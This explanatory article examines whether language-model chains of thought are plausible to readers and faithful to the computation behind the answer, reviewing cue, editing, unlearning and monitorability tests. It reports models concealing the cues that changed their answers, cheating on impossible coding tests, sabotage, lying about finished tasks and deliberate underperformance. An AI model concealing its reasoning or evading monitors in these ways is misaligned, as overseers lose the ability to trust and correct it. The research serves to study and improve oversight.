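# Training and selecting chains of thought that are both plausible to humans and faithful to the model's computation

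## What does it mean for a chain of thought to be plausible, and what does it mean for it to be faithful?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a prompt and its final answer, as a step towards that answer. Researchers call it plausible if it makes sense to a human reader and convinces them, and faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. People who rely on language models usually want both, but plausibility does not guarantee faithfulness, because a model can write a convincing derivation of an answer that it reached in a different way.

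### Language models and their reasoning

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by hand-written rules. The model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. During pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, which gives it broad knowledge of language and the world. During post-training, they refine it for particular uses.

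Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code.

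Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. If a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm and told to work step by step, it will typically write out Pythagoras' theorem, find that the third side is 13 cm, and add the sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. During training, the chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains were also hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

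Models probably use their chain of thought to solve hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through the layers in only one direction. The model can bring a late result back to the early layers only by writing it as a token and reading it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. On easier questions, the model may have the answer before it writes any reasoning, so the text need not show how it reached that answer.

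### Two definitions

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness predate chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses explanations of NLP systems in general. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applies both terms to the explanations that language models write about themselves, including chains of thought. It calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning.

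Plausibility depends on how a reader judges the text, while faithfulness depends on whether the text matches a computation that the reader cannot see. Asking people to rate explanations can therefore only measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

They also reject using whether explanations help people do their jobs as a test of faithfulness. A tool that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on could instead highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

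Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded standard. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a workable one in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The text should be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning that it identifies the factors that mattered causally and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It may leave out the rest, since a large model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each token, too many to read.

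### One question, four chains of thought

Researchers often probe reasoning with a cue, a hint placed in the prompt to see whether it changes the answer and whether the reasoning admits it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, for example, added the words "A Stanford professor guessed" and a number to arithmetic problems. An invented question of the same kind shows how the two properties combine:

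*Which of these cities lies furthest north: (A) Athens, (B) New York, (C) Rome or (D) Madrid? A professor guessed B.*

The right answer is Rome, at nearly 42 degrees; New York is a little below 41. Suppose a model answers B, but answers C when the sentence about the professor is removed. The guess therefore changed the answer. The model might write any of the following four chains of thought before answering B.

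| Chain of thought | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "My memory of the latitudes is shaky and favours Rome. A professor probably knows better, so B." | Yes | Yes |
| "Colder winters go with higher latitudes. New York gets heavy snow, while the other three are in southern Europe and have mild winters, so B." | Yes | No |
| "Rome fits the latitudes best. The word 'professor' stands next to B. Whatever stands next to 'professor' becomes the answer, so B." | No | Yes |
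| "New York has the longest name of the four, and cities with long names lie further north, so B." | No | No |

The snow argument is the more worrying chain because many readers would accept it, and nothing in it shows that the professor had any influence. It is also wrong, since southern Europe is much milder than the American east coast at the same latitude. The chain about the word "professor" does show the influence, but nobody would accept it as a reason. Agarwal and colleagues give a less extreme example of an explanation that is accurate but not plausible. A model asked for 5! may have memorised the answer, 120. A faithful account would mention the memory, which doesn't help a student who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

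The last column of the table depends on what we assumed about the model. In another model, reasoning about snow might have produced the answer B without any influence from the professor's guess. The snow argument would then be faithful and the deferential one unfaithful, even though the wording of both would be the same.

### Legible, correct and monitorable

Three other properties are easy to confuse with these two. A chain of thought is legible if a human reader can understand it unaided. All four chains above are legible, including the one about long names. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility from 0 to 4 and deliberately ignores the quality of the reasoning, so a confused chain that pursues wrong approaches can still score 4. It separately grades coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps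 a reader would need to reach the same answer. A chain in a language the reader does not know scores 0 for legibility but may score 4 for coverage once an expert has translated it. A chain must be legible to be plausible, because people aren't convinced by reasoning they can't follow, but it can be faithful without being legible.

Correctness is also separate from faithfulness. The answer B is wrong in every row of the table, but two of the rows are faithful. Barez and colleagues treat sound logic as optional for faithfulness because an accurate account of bad reasoning will include its mistakes. A correct answer can also follow an unfaithful chain of thought. They describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, later writes 13 without comment, and gets the right perimeter using steps that are missing from the text.

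Reasoning can be plausible and still be wrong, even when the reader has the reference answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. All three accepted the analysis, which blamed a buffer overflow on null characters hidden inside a string. Human reviewers rejected it because the functions in question all stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen that way.

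Safety researchers have increasingly turned to monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify given properties of a model's behaviour. A monitor is a person or model that reads a chain of thought to predict or detect something about that behaviour. Monitorability therefore depends on both the monitor and the property being identified. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability differently. In its faithfulness test, an observer reads the reasoning and tries to predict the model's answer to a similar but altered question. In its monitorability test, a monitor reads only the reasoning and tries to detect that something in the prompt changed the answer.

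Emmons and colleagues prefer monitorability because it is concrete. Nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning, so nobody can check a chain of thought against it directly. Monitorability is also a weaker requirement than full faithfulness. Korbak and colleagues note that an incomplete chain of thought can still reveal an intention to misbehave, which may be enough for a monitor.

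Evidence that a chain of thought is plausible is weak evidence that it is faithful, and vice versa. Li and colleagues report a case in each direction. In their security study, they removed an internal signal associated with spotting vulnerabilities, and the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals of the same kind. This gives the stated reasoning some causal support, but the jury's grades for the model's analyses were exactly right only 42% of the time, when labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In the other study, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that an authority's hint had changed from those it had not, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. The monitor's success was not shown to depend on the reasoning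 either, since a simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well.

### Two paths from prompt to answer

"Accurately reflects the computation" is hard to turn into a test. Jia and colleagues make it more precise by asking how information gets from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). It can travel through the chain of thought (C), or it can go straight there:

prompt → reasoning → answer

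prompt → answer

In the snow example, the professor's guess influenced the answer by the direct path, bypassing the reasoning. On this view, reasoning is faithful when the information that determines the answer passes through it. Jia and colleagues set three requirements for faithful reasoning. The first two use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain, 1 when two options are equally likely and 2 when four are.

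- **Sufficiency:** H(A|C) is low. Someone who has read the reasoning is left with little doubt about the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P;A|C) is close to zero. I stands for mutual information, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Once a reader has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing to their ability to predict the answer, because everything in it that mattered is already in the reasoning.
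- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the reasoning. Change the reasoning and the answer changes.

Four small cases show how these come apart. In each of them the model faces a multiple-choice question with four options.

| Case | Doubt left after reading the reasoning, H(A\|C) | Part of that doubt the prompt removes, I(P;A\|C) | Does the answer depend on the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
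| The model settles on B while reading the prompt, then writes a derivation of B | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |
| The reasoning narrows the options to two, and the professor's guess, equally likely to favour either, decides | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| The reasoning narrows the options to two, and chance decides | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes |
| The reasoning points to one option, but a cue overrides it in 1 prompt out of 50 | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | Yes, except in those prompts |

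The derivation written after the fact is sufficient and complete but not necessary. Reasoning that leaves a tie for the professor to break is necessary but neither sufficient nor complete. If chance breaks the tie instead, the reasoning is complete, because the prompt contains no further clue, but still not sufficient.

Jia and colleagues call the three requirements logically independent, which is slightly too strong. Since I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C), the prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the reasoning leaves, so reasoning that leaves none is automatically complete. But the requirement is only that H(A|C) be low, and the rare override meets it with an average of 0.14 bits. All of that uncertainty comes from the few prompts in which the reasoning points to one option and the cue produces another, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

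A reader can establish the other two requirements from the text of a chain of thought, but not necessity. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates stepwise reasoning, in which the model computes the answer from the intermediate step it has written, from skip-step reasoning, in which it computes the answer from the prompt and ignores that step. Given "add 3 and 4, then double the result", both kinds of model write 7 and then 14. If someone replaces the 7 with an 8, the stepwise model answers 16, while the skip-step model still answers 14. Measuring any of these requirements in a large model is harder, and so is training a model to meet them.

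Requiring necessity also makes this standard stricter than the 2020 definition. A model could choose B because of the professor and then write that it did so, without that statement affecting its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg could count the statement as faithful, but Jia and colleagues would not. Neither would Barez and colleagues, who also require the conclusion to depend on the stated steps. The stricter view seems right for a chain of thought, because the text comes before the answer and is supposed to lead to it. If the answer doesn't depend on the text, nothing in the computation keeps the text true the next time. None of the three requirements involves a human reader, so a chain of thought written in a code that only the model can use could satisfy them all without being plausible to anyone.

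### Trust that the reasoning has not earned

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues describe a physician whose model predicts epilepsy, with an explanation based on blood counts and hormone levels, when the prediction actually depends on the day of the week of the appointment. Without an explanation, the physician might have looked further, but the plausible one removes the reason to do so. Such explanations can also mislead engineers. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies the cyclist as a static sign and reports no obstacles ahead, so its developers look for the wrong fault.

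These cases are hypothetical, but there is evidence for the mechanism. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which different groups of people saw different kinds of explanation and could not check the answers. Reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also notes that explanations often increase perceived reliability even when the explanations are incorrect.

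Whether a persuasive explanation leaves people worse off depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones accept 60% of each. They accept 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 80% for both, they accept 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones, a gain of 14 right and 6 wrong. That may be worthwhile in a pub quiz, but it leaves users worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, as is likely in medicine and criminal justice.

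People also rely on chains of thought in these areas. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and found that 21.7% made a central claim that depends on the reasoning being faithful to the model's computation. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

Some uses of a chain of thought don't require it to be faithful. A textbook derivation serves the student working out 5! well, however the model arrived at 120. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, and an argument can be good or bad regardless of what caused the model to produce it. A reader with an atlas can quickly refute the claim about snow and latitude. But the judge and the physician read the reasoning because they cannot check the answer themselves,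 so they need a true account of where the answer came from.

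## How can anyone test whether a chain of thought is faithful?

Nobody can check a chain of thought directly against the model's computation, so every test of faithfulness is indirect. Researchers change the prompt, the reasoning or the model, then check whether the effects on the answer and the text are what they would expect if the text were true. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) built several such tests for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, each meant to rule out one way of being unfaithful. They concede that without ground truth nobody knows how much weight to give each test.

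### Adding a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, they put biased worked examples in the prompt. The models' answers followed the bias, while their chains of thought gave other reasons. Later versions usually attach the cue to the question itself. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large one on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The procedure has four steps:

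1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

Young used 498 exam questions and six kinds of cue. One kind only reordered the options, which leaves no wording for the reasoning to acknowledge. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and a judge model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the cue:

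| Cue | What the prompt claims | Chains of thought that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% |

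The test is useful because the experimenter knows what changed the answer. But it covers only influences that somebody thought to plant, and a model that reports those may still leave out every other influence. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised biased examples as unrealistic.

Measured rates of acknowledgment depend on how the test is run. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues 39% of the time, while Young later found 74.8% for the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and different judging criteria. The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. A rough keyword search found references to the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

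### Editing the reasoning

Editing tests leave the prompt alone and change the chain of thought, to see whether the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four kinds of edit:

- They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They had another model write a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
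- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They had another model paraphrase it.

In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and answered 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended at least partly on its reasoning.

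The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Giving the model dots instead of a chain of thought brought no gain in accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra computation. Paraphrasing the chain of thought barely reduced accuracy, which is evidence against a private code in the wording. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did, probably because the largest could already answer many of the questions without reasoning first.

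Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) offer a finer measure in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and measure how far the right answer still leads its strongest rival in the model's scores:

effect of the step = 100 × (lead before − lead after) / |lead before|

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. On a set of logic puzzles, the effect averaged 84.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B. The negative average means that corrupting Gemma's reasoning made it more confident of the right answer. Gemma solved 99% of the puzzles, so its accuracy alone would not have shown that it wasn't using its reasoning.

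Across models and tasks, the effect of corrupting a step peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and later steps contributed little. A single judgment of a whole chain can therefore hide steps that contribute little. Because the test deletes everything after the corrupted step, its score combines the effect of the error with the effect of losing the remaining text.

Editing tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning is accurate. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning could be accurate even if the model wrote it after settling on an answer, and could be false even if it changes the answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, add that a model can restore a deleted fact from its own weights. The answer may then survive the edit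 even though the original text was true. A planted mistake can also distract the model from whatever it would otherwise have relied on, so the answer may change even if the original text was false.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A person or another model can also read the reasoning and predict the model's answer to an altered question. The experimenter then asks the model that question. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well these predictions match the model's actual answers.

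The model in the previous section chose New York as the northernmost city because a professor had guessed it, but wrote that snowy places lie further north. One way to test this explanation is to replace New York with Denver and have the professor guess Madrid. An observer who believes the argument about snow will predict Denver, but the model will follow the professor and answer Madrid, so the failed prediction exposes the unfaithful reasoning. If the professor guesses Denver instead, the prediction comes true and the unfaithful reasoning goes undetected. The test works only when the stated reason and the real one lead to different answers to the altered question.

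Observers can also use their own knowledge to predict the model's answers. If the altered question is easy and the model usually gets easy questions right, an observer can predict its answer without reading the reasoning. A fair test therefore compares the predictions of observers who have seen the reasoning with those of observers who have not.

Successful prediction does not show that a chain of thought is complete either. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, note that reasoning can be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the answer and still omit the cue. Tutek and colleagues go further and consider prediction tests valid only if the prompt cannot influence the answer except through the explanation. That condition rarely holds in language models. Still, many readers want an explanation to tell them what the model will do next, and this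 test comes closest to measuring that.

### Making the model forget a step

Since a model can use its weights to restore a fact deleted from its chain of thought, Tutek and colleagues try to remove the fact from the weights. Suppose the reasoning states that metals conduct heat and concludes that a metal spoon will get hot in soup. If the model uses that fact, removing it from the weights should change the answer. They take questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, and split the reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they briefly train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely, then ask the copy for an answer without reasoning. If any copy gives a different answer, they count the chain of thought as faithful.

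This training could simply damage the model, so the experiments included controls. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentence by 43% on average. The model kept 98.3% of its answers to a sample of other questions, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

Across four models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. It changed the answer more often than planted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. For Llama-3-8B on those science questions, unlearning changed the answer in 40% of cases and planted mistakes in 16%, which suggests that editing can miss a lot of knowledge that the model uses.

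The researchers treat their figure as a lower bound on faithfulness because the test cannot show why an answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer could mean that the unlearning failed, that the model had another way to reach the answer, or that the reasoning was unfaithful.

Positive results are also limited, because the researchers include only questions that the model answers the same way without reasoning. Otherwise they couldn't assume that it used the same knowledge both times. A positive result shows that the text states something the model relies on, but not that the model needed to write it. This doesn't meet the previous section's stricter standard, which requires the answer to depend on the text.

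The steps that affected the model's answer most in this test were often not the ones people found most plausible. Participants rated how well individual steps supported the answer, and their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps. The correlation rose to 0.27 after excluding steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

### Looking at the flow of information

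Jia and colleagues measure their three requirements, sufficiency, completeness and necessity, without a specially designed cue. To measure sufficiency, they give a separate model only the reasoning and calculate that model's uncertainty about the answer. They use masks and gradients to measure completeness and necessity.

To test necessity, Jia and colleagues mask the reasoning so that the model can't use it when answering, then measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives B a probability of 90%. If that falls to 30% without the reasoning, the divergence is about 1.15 bits. If it falls only to 88%, the divergence is about 0.003 bits, and the reasoning seems to have been almost irrelevant.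 To test completeness, they mask the prompt instead. A large change then means that the answer depended on something in the prompt that the reasoning had left out.

Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. Jia and colleagues add up these sensitivities and calculate the shares that come from the reasoning and from the prompt. A larger share from the reasoning suggests that the answer depends on it more.

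Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using difficult science questions on which a cue had changed the answer. Four judge models checked for an acknowledgement that the cue had influenced the answer. By that standard, Qwen3-8B was faithful in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The measure of sufficiency and both gradient measures ranked the models in the same order. The masking measure of necessity reversed this order, because blocking the reasoning shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less. In a model trained to repair code, the masking measure of completeness varied erratically with how certain the model was of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

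This is weak evidence for the gradient measures, because the comparison covered only two models and a random ranking would be right half the time. The standard of comparison was also a cue test, so the check has the same weaknesses as cue tests. Another problem is that the shares are sums over tokens, so a model could raise its score just by writing more. If every token is equally sensitive, 300 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token prompt receive a share of 75%, and 900 tokens receive 90%.

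In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to concepts. They find the features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, remove them, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

Removing the shared features had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other active features. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some causally important features also never appeared in the written reasoning. So even with access to the model's internals, a resemblance between the reasoning and the computation is weak evidence that one drives the other.

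### Does leaving out a cue prove unfaithfulness?

Much of the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful comes from cue tests. In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava replied to Barez and colleagues that these tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They argue that a short text has to leave out most of a large computation, and the cue may be one of the things it omits.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the cue that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to these chains. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the unlearning test could assess counted as faithful, on every dataset and with every cue. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases. The results differ because the tests measure different things, and a chain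 can depend on real knowledge without mentioning the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question, to see whether at least one would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that Gemma-3-4B would mention it at least once rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model can report the cue but often leaves it out for brevity. However, a monitor normally sees only one chain, and a model that mentions the cue in one chain out of ten has an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They answer that random honesty would not explain why repeated sampling hardly helped the small models with two other kinds of cue. But 16 attempts would also hardly help a model that mentions those cues at random in one chain out of a thousand.

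Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a cue's direct influence on the answer from its influence through the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model wrote under the influence of a cue but that did not mention the cue, and placed it after the original prompt, which did not contain the cue. The probability of the cued answer rose, so the reasoning carried some of the cue's influence. In many cases this indirect effect was about as large as the direct one.

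Suppose, in the snow example, that the professor's guess leads the model to write the argument about snow, and that argument then leads it to answer New York. The text helps cause the answer, and could even meet all three of Jia and colleagues' requirements, since everything that determines the answer passes through it. But a reader can't learn from it that the model would have argued for Rome without the professor's guess. Whether this chain is faithful depends on whether it must explain only how the text led to the answer or also what shaped the text, which is still in dispute. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted cue doesn't prove the reasoning had no effect on the answer. But for a reader who wants to know why the model answered as it did, leaving out the decisive influence is a serious failure, whether or not it is called unfaithfulness.

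Even deciding whether a chain mentions a cue is hard. When Zaman and Srivastava's judge model reported a mention, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found 31% of the actual mentions. They repeated the comparisons with the unlearning and dots tests on chains that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified the 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me* in three ways and got different rates of acknowledgment. A keyword search found that 74.4% of the chains acknowledged the cue. Adding a panel of three models to judge the chains that contained no keyword raised the figure to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged every chain, the figure was 69.7%. The method also changed how the 12 models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keywords and panel, but seventh with Sonnet.

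The keyword search and Sonnet differed most on the professor's opinion, at 97.3% against 53.9%. In one of Young's examples, the chain mentions that the professor suggested B, then claims to reach B as well after careful analysis. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, since one tests whether the text mentions the cue and the other whether it presents the cue as a reason. But in all these cases the model had given a different answer before the cue was added, so the claim of independent agreement is probably false. Sonnet's reading is therefore better for measuring faithfulness, though a mention may be enough for a monitor that only needs a warning.

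### Testing monitorability instead

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI avoid much of this dispute by presenting a suite of tests for whether a monitor can detect particular behaviour. Like Emmons and colleagues, they argue that useful monitoring does not require full faithfulness.

A monitor's score depends on both its recall, the share of real cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. The G-mean, or geometric mean, is the square root of their product. Suppose a monitor catches 20 of 100 cases of cheating and wrongly flags 5 of 100 honest runs. Its recall is 0.20 and its specificity is 0.95, so its G-mean is √(0.20 × 0.95), or about 0.44. Flipping a coin for each run would give a higher G-mean, 0.50, because the monitor misses so many cases of cheating.

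Accuracy would be a poor substitute for the G-mean. If one run in 100 involves cheating, a monitor that never flags a run is right 99% of the time, but its recall and G-mean are both zero. The G-mean also doesn't change merely because one model cheats more often than another, so it can be used to compare models. Guan and colleagues report its square, which would be 0.19 for the monitor above and 0.25 for the coin.

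Their suite contains three kinds of test. Intervention tests resemble cue tests, but the researchers run the model many times with and without the change, because a model may choose the suggested answer by chance. In their example, a model picks that answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the cases, but nobody can tell which ones. A monitor therefore gets full marks for recall if it flags 71% of them. This standard is lenient because the hint may account for more cases than the minimum. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, the hint is responsible for 94% of the cases, and a monitor could miss about a quarter of these and still get full marks.

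Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution. In one, the model must find the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes, each relying on particular results from relativity. If the model gets the answer right, it almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to find that route in the reasoning. Process tests come closer than the other tests to checking the reasoning against a known process. But a wrong answer does not show that the model took none of the routes, since it may have made an arithmetic error. The test therefore measures only recall and sets specificity to 1.

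Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result shows what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the code still passes its tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to detect it. Labels are harder to assign when the misconduct is less clear-cut. In some sabotage tasks, monitors flagged failed sabotage attempts, which the scoring counted as false alarms. Monitors also did badly when a model only had to lie about having finished a task, probably because such a lie takes no reasoning.

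In most of these tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the model's actions and final answer. The researchers used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's own reasoning models. Legibility scores measure something different, although unreadable reasoning should also lower a monitor's score.

Guan and colleagues checked that the suite could detect a decline in monitorability by training a model to write uninformative reasoning, and the model's overall score fell sharply. When they penalised another model only for mentioning three topics, just one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop. A smaller set of tests could easily miss such a narrow loss, even if developers never trained on the tests.

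One test in the suite also gave a misleading result. Researchers gave a model a reason to answer badly on purpose, and its monitorability seemed to fall late in training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) traces this apparent fall to how the researchers selected questions. They had kept every question on which the intervention appeared to have an effect, but when the true effect is zero, about half of all questions appear to show one by chance. By the end of training the model had largely stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor was penalized for missing behavior that had not occurred. The researchers now use some of the runs to choose questions and the rest to compute the score. With this method, too few questions qualify late in training for them to report a score.

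## Why does ordinary training not produce both properties by itself?

No ordinary stage of training checks whether a chain of thought matches the computation behind the answer. Pre-training and preference training reward text that seems right to people, which makes reasoning plausible but not necessarily faithful. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, so it favors reasoning that helps the model reach that result, whether or not it informs a reader.

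### Imitating human text

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text that people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this makes its explanations plausible by default, because it learns what explanations look like from trillions of tokens of human writing. But a worked solution in a textbook shows how a person would solve the problem, not how the model does.

Developers also train models to imitate the reasoning of stronger models, which can teach them to mention cues that influence their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains of thought. When a professor's opinion changed its answer, the model acknowledged this 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. When the cue was a black square next to an option, the rate was 9%, compared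 with 25% for R1. Imitation is also limited as a way to produce faithfulness, because the copied reasoning describes what influenced the stronger model, and different things may influence the model that copies it.

### Rewarding what people prefer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's judgments usually scores each response. It receives the prompt and the response but has no access to the computation that produced the response. A true explanation of that computation and an invented one therefore get the same score if they look equally good, and the invented one scores higher if it looks better.

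Chua and Evans compared pairs of responses in which the same reasoning model gave the same cued answer to the same question, but only one response acknowledged the cue. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each response for how well it followed instructions, as a stand-in for the reward models that companies train with but do not publish. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that did not acknowledge the cue in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the reasoning model. One possible reason is that a reward model isn't given the information that the cue changed the answer, so it can score an accurate admission as a mistake.

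*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) reports a similar effect with two publicly available reward models. In one experiment, a Llama model was told not to rely on stereotypes and had to fill in "his" or "her" in sentences that mentioned a profession. Mentioning the profession raised the share of stereotyped answers by 7.6 percentage points. When a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the effect grew to 20.9 points, but the share of responses that acknowledged the profession's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. Any reward that depends on the text of the reasoning can create this kind of pressure.

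### Rewarding only the answer

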